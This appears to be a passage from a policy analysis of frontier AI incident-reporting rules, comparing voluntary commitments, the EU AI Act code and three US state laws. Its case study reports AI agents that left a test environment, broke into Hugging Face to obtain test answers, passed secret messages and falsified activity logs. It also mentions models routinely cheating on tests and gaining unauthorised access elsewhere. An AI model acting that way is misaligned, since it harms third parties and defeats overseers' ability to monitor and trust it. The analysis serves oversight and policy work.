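Two studies have scored companies on sharing, using different evidence. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined the 16 companies that had signed the US government's 2023 voluntary commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every item, agreeing on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

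Four of the indicators concerned information sharing. All 16 companies had joined an information-sharing forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only seven (43.8%) belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks, and nine (56.3%) shared information with other companies. Two (12.5%), OpenAI and Anthropic, received credit for sharing with government. Both had signed memoranda that let the institute test their models directly.

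A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of sharing. The companies had never promised to publish what they shared, so the true figures may be higher. But although all 16 companies belonged to a forum, only seven belonged to one that visibly exchanged information about risks, so membership alone does not show that a company reports them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, against 65 weighted criteria. One criterion was whether the company commits to sharing information with other companies and government bodies. Firm commitments that specified the information and the recipient scored highest, while words such as "may" lowered the score.

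| Score for information sharing | Companies |
|---|---|
| 90% | Anthropic, G42 |
| 75% | Amazon |
| 50% | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
| 25% | Meta, xAI, Cohere |
| 10% | OpenAI, Microsoft, Naver |
| 0% | Magic |

The researchers disclose that their employer, SaferAI, helped to write G42's framework. The scores are also weak evidence of conduct. OpenAI scored 10%, but it was one of the two companies that Wang and colleagues credited with sharing information with government.

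Companies can also weaken their written promises. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 committed the company to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but the August 2025 version stated only that it "may" do so. Because a company can revise its own duty to report, its promise offers little assurance to a rival deciding whether to report alone.

### False and incomplete reports

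Developers can make mistakes in their reports, or lie. For a regulatory scheme, Kolt and colleagues propose legal penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and auditors approved by the regulator to help detect it.

Both measures work better against errors in a report than against omissions. An auditor can repeat a test or compare a figure with the company's logs. To find an unreported incident, the auditor has to search those logs without knowing what to look for, and Anthropic itself took months to discover the visa applications. Penalties for negligence also encourage delay, because a company that fears punishment for errors will finish its investigation before it reports, while other developers need an early warning. The law could exempt preliminary notices from these penalties, as long as the company marks them as preliminary and corrects them later.

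Judging by their safety frameworks, few companies seem ready for such scrutiny. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies a score of zero for involving internal auditors. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. None of the 12 committed to leaving outside evaluators' findings unchanged. An auditor offers little protection if the company can edit the findings, so Kolt and colleagues' proposal that the regulator approve the auditors matters.

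### Information hazards

Kolt and colleagues propose protecting dangerous details by limiting who can see them and by using channels as secure as developers' best internal systems. The Forum's disclosure tiers follow a similar principle.

A secure channel protects a report only until it arrives. After that, the report's safety depends on the recipient. Wang and colleagues found little public evidence that companies protect even their own model weights well. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the commitment to do so. Some may have good security and sensible reasons not to describe it, and others develop few models of their own. Still, a developer would want more assurance before sending a rival the results of a pathogen test.

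Narrow access can keep a warning from people who need to act on it. If a developer discovers a method that defeats the safeguards of several companies' models, all those companies need to know quickly, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Limits on use are also hard to enforce, because an engineer who reads how a competitor's model became better at finding software flaws cannot forget it when designing the next product.

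Developers can reduce the risk by withholding the full attack and sharing a defence, such as a filter that blocks the method or a test that detects the weakness. This works well for a known way of bypassing safeguards, but it is much less useful for a new and dangerous capability, because there may not yet be a defence to share.

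## What laws and voluntary practice have adopted

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on the training of dual-use foundation models, on who owned and held the weights, and on the results of red-teaming. Kolt and colleagues pointed out in their 2024 paper that the order did not specify what the reports had to contain. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

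The main reporting laws now come from the EU and three US states. These laws include much of what the paper proposed for governments, but very little of what it proposed for rival developers and independent experts.

### The European rules

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details the providers' duties, and companies may sign it as a way of meeting them.

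A company that signs the code gives the AI Office a "model report" by the time it puts a model on the market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, describes the safeguards and their limitations, and outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. It also includes all test results that bear on the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can use the samples to check whether the company's summary matches what the model did. The company updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed or the company is about to release a successor.

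This is close to the governmental half of the 2024 scheme, and it specifies when the report is due, which Kolt and colleagues left open. But the report is due at market release, so it can arrive long after a company has begun using the model internally.

Incidents have their own deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, gives 15 days as the longest deadline. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The root cause can follow in updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. This schedule addresses the Frontier Model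 Forum's complaint about deadlines that assume a company already knows the cause.

The code does not require companies to file an incident report for a near miss, though a near miss can oblige them to update their model report. A full incident report should also mention any related pattern of near misses. The AI Office may therefore learn of near misses, but later and in less detail than Kolt and colleagues wanted.

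The experts who led the drafting of the code doubted that the AI Office could use all this material. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code, they called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They had written the code for about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the computing threshold.

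### Three state laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader AI safety bill in 2024 and then signed a narrower one, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). New York and Illinois then passed similar laws. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, takes effect the same day, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

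All three laws cover models above 10²⁶ training operations, the threshold in Biden's order. They also define a "critical safety incident" identically, as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
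- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour during a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

This definition is much narrower than the 2024 proposal by Kolt and colleagues, who wanted a complete report of any theft of a frontier model's weights. Under these laws, the developer has no duty to report such a theft as an incident unless somebody is hurt or the theft leads to a catastrophe.

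California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer can't wait for its investigation to finish. In all three states the limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report can be very short. On California's form, the developer gives the date, why the event qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved internal use.

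The laws also give governments some information about unreleased models. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer may choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the state's office must agree to the change. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. California and Illinois expressly allow officials to share incident reports with the federal government, but give no such permission for the internal-use summaries. New York allows its office to share both.

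New York also addresses the problem of government capacity by charging large developers for the cost of running the office that receives their reports, so the office does not depend entirely on the state budget.

### Federal guidance

In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. This voluntary guidance is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, AI systems that take actions on their own. It uses the term "control incident" for cases where an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and so undermines its operator's rules, controls or security, even if the effects stay inside the company. A near miss is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but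 did not become one.

The guidance asks developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. Notifying affected parties fills a gap in the 2024 scheme, which gave victims no right to a report. The definition covers much more than the state laws. The unwanted visa applications by Anthropic's test model would probably count as a control incident, even though they injured nobody.

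The guidance creates no legal duty. But Curi, Caputo and Fried reported that Anthropic's breaches had also prompted the White House to mandate reporting.

### How the rules compare with the proposal

| Subject | 2024 proposal | EU Act and code | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training information | Details of current and upcoming training runs, to governments | Model report to the AI Office, with an outline of development plans | No general duty to report training details |
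| Incidents | To governments, participating developers and experts, with no set deadline | To the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities, within 2 to 15 days | To state officials within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York and Illinois) |
| Near misses | Same recipients as incidents | No separate report, but may require an updated model report | No duty, unless the event is deception that meets the definition above |
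| Sharing with rivals | A condition of receiving information | Encouraged | No duty; states compile anonymised annual reports |
| Expert access | Experts receive information on risks and mitigations | Outside evaluators' available reports go to the AI Office | Developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part; Illinois requires annual audits from 2028 |
| Safe harbour | Protection from liability arising from participation | A report is not an admission of wrongdoing | Reports exempt from public-records requests; New York preserves other legal remedies |
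| Penalties for false reports | Sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting | Fines under the AI Act | Civil penalties in California; in New York, up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Governments probably left out reciprocity because a legislature can order companies to report. But an order to inform the state doesn't help another developer whose model has the same fault. That developer still depends on public announcements or on voluntary channels such as the Forum's sharing agreement.

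The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but an exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith also narrows the penalties. Illinois adds an independent auditor, whose pay cannot depend on the findings. However, the audit covers compliance with the section on safety frameworks and publications, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor may check whether a company has a process for identifying incidents without having to look for ones it failed to report.

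### The Hugging Face breach

The most important test of these rules came in the summer of 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. The agents left the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

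KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that Hugging Face, the victim, detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI's announcement was prompt if measured from the day it made that connection. But Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reported that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, about two months earlier, so it is hard to say how late OpenAI was. A deadline that runs from discovery depends heavily on what counts as discovering an incident, and the company usually holds the evidence.

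California did not require a report at all. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, mostly death or injury, and the breach caused nothing of the kind. Only the provision on deception was left. As Arnold and Llerena explain, it has three conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

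1. **The model used deception against its developer.** In July this was uncertain, because the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
2. **The behaviour occurred outside a test designed to elicit it.** The agents were taking a test, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. This condition was arguably met.
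3. **The behaviour demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.** This was the hardest to establish, since the damage was limited and a long way from mass injury or $1 billion of losses.

The case on deception grew stronger in late August, when the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. The third condition was still in doubt, and the state did not change its position. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

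That is a reasonable reading of the statute, but it shows a flaw in the law's design. Officials would need to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had received and how hard they were to stop before they could tell whether the breach revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. A report is supposed to supply those facts, so Arnold and Llerena argue that the law should not require a company to establish them before it has to report.

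The public learned more because OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate, but the company limited what they could examine. According to Mission Local, it restricted their inquiry to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation. An investigator with legal powers could ask what OpenAI knew in May, a question the outside researchers could not pursue.

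### The European duty

OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It is debatable whether the Act required this. The Act's duties apply to providers of advanced models on the EU market, and one of the two models was unreleased, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not cover an internal test of that model. It could also argue that the harm was not serious enough to require a report.

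The code's wording supports the opposite reading. It covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, and its five-day deadline expressly applies to cyberattacks. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was apparently already public. On balance, the duty to report seems to apply, at least to a company that has signed the code. However, the code is a voluntary guide to the Act and cannot extend the Act's scope.

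Even so, the European system worked better than California's in this case, because a regulator received a notice. But GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

### Other cases that summer

The Hugging Face breach was one of several. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover these cases either. The German case is the most troubling for a voluntary system because the public learned of it about four months later, from journalists.

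Less than a month after the breach, OpenAI also voluntarily announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own (Fortune, 2026). It paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers routinely share this kind of finding with governments, rivals and experts. Under SB 53, the state might learn of it from a quarterly summary, and the public might learn of it from the report that accompanies a release.

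The publication duties may prove easier to enforce than the incident duty, because anyone can check whether a promised document exists, but nobody outside a company can check for an unreported incident. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI may therefore have broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

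### How broad the duty should be

The breach changed OpenAI's public position on SB 53. The company had earlier opposed the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, but in August it asked California to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, also concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

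GovAI makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
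7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The Frontier Model Forum's warning against broad mandatory triggers applies mainly to the first two. There is some evidence that officials would receive too many minor reports. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, so a duty to report every attempt could produce an enormous number of notices. The summer's cases are evidence against leaving near misses to voluntary exchange. Governments were not part of the Forum's pilot, so they might not have learned of the cases if companies had shared them only there.

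The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a broad reporting duty can be tolerable if the initial report is short and fuller details are due later or on request. They would let agencies adjust the definition of a reportable event as they learn which events matter. A sensible rule might require notice when an agent leaves its test environment or reaches somebody else's system. This would have covered the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications, while leaving ordinary cheating on tests to periodic summaries.

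A wider duty to report must also avoid punishing companies that look for problems. The state laws require summaries of any assessment of internal risk, but set few minimum standards for the assessment itself. Arnold and Llerena warn that this gives companies a reason to test less. The remedy is to require the tests as well as the report, as with compulsory disclosure of test results.

### Whether the paper influenced the rules

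The later laws' resemblance to the 2024 scheme is not good evidence that the scheme influenced them. Kolt and colleagues wrote that their categories broadly matched the disclosure requirements in Biden's order, the EU's AI Act and a UK proposal for reporting AI risks, so some of the similarity exists because the paper followed the law. The state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations also appeared in Biden's order before the paper used it.

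The paper has a closer connection to the EU code through its second author, Markus Anderljung, who was one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter. He could have brought the paper's ideas to the code, but he worked with eight other chairs and vice-chairs through several rounds of public comment, and the Act had already fixed the basic duties. He and his co-author Lennart Heim were at the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2024, so the centre's 2026 brief is not fully independent support for the proposal either.

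The documents themselves offer little evidence that *Responsible reporting* influenced these laws. In the findings of SB 53, the legislature credits the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models instead. A revised version of *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) cites the paper, but that shows influence on other researchers, not on legislators. Statutes rarely cite academic work, so the lack of a citation does not rule out influence. Still, the paper is better described as an early and unusually complete statement of ideas already in circulation than as the origin of these laws.
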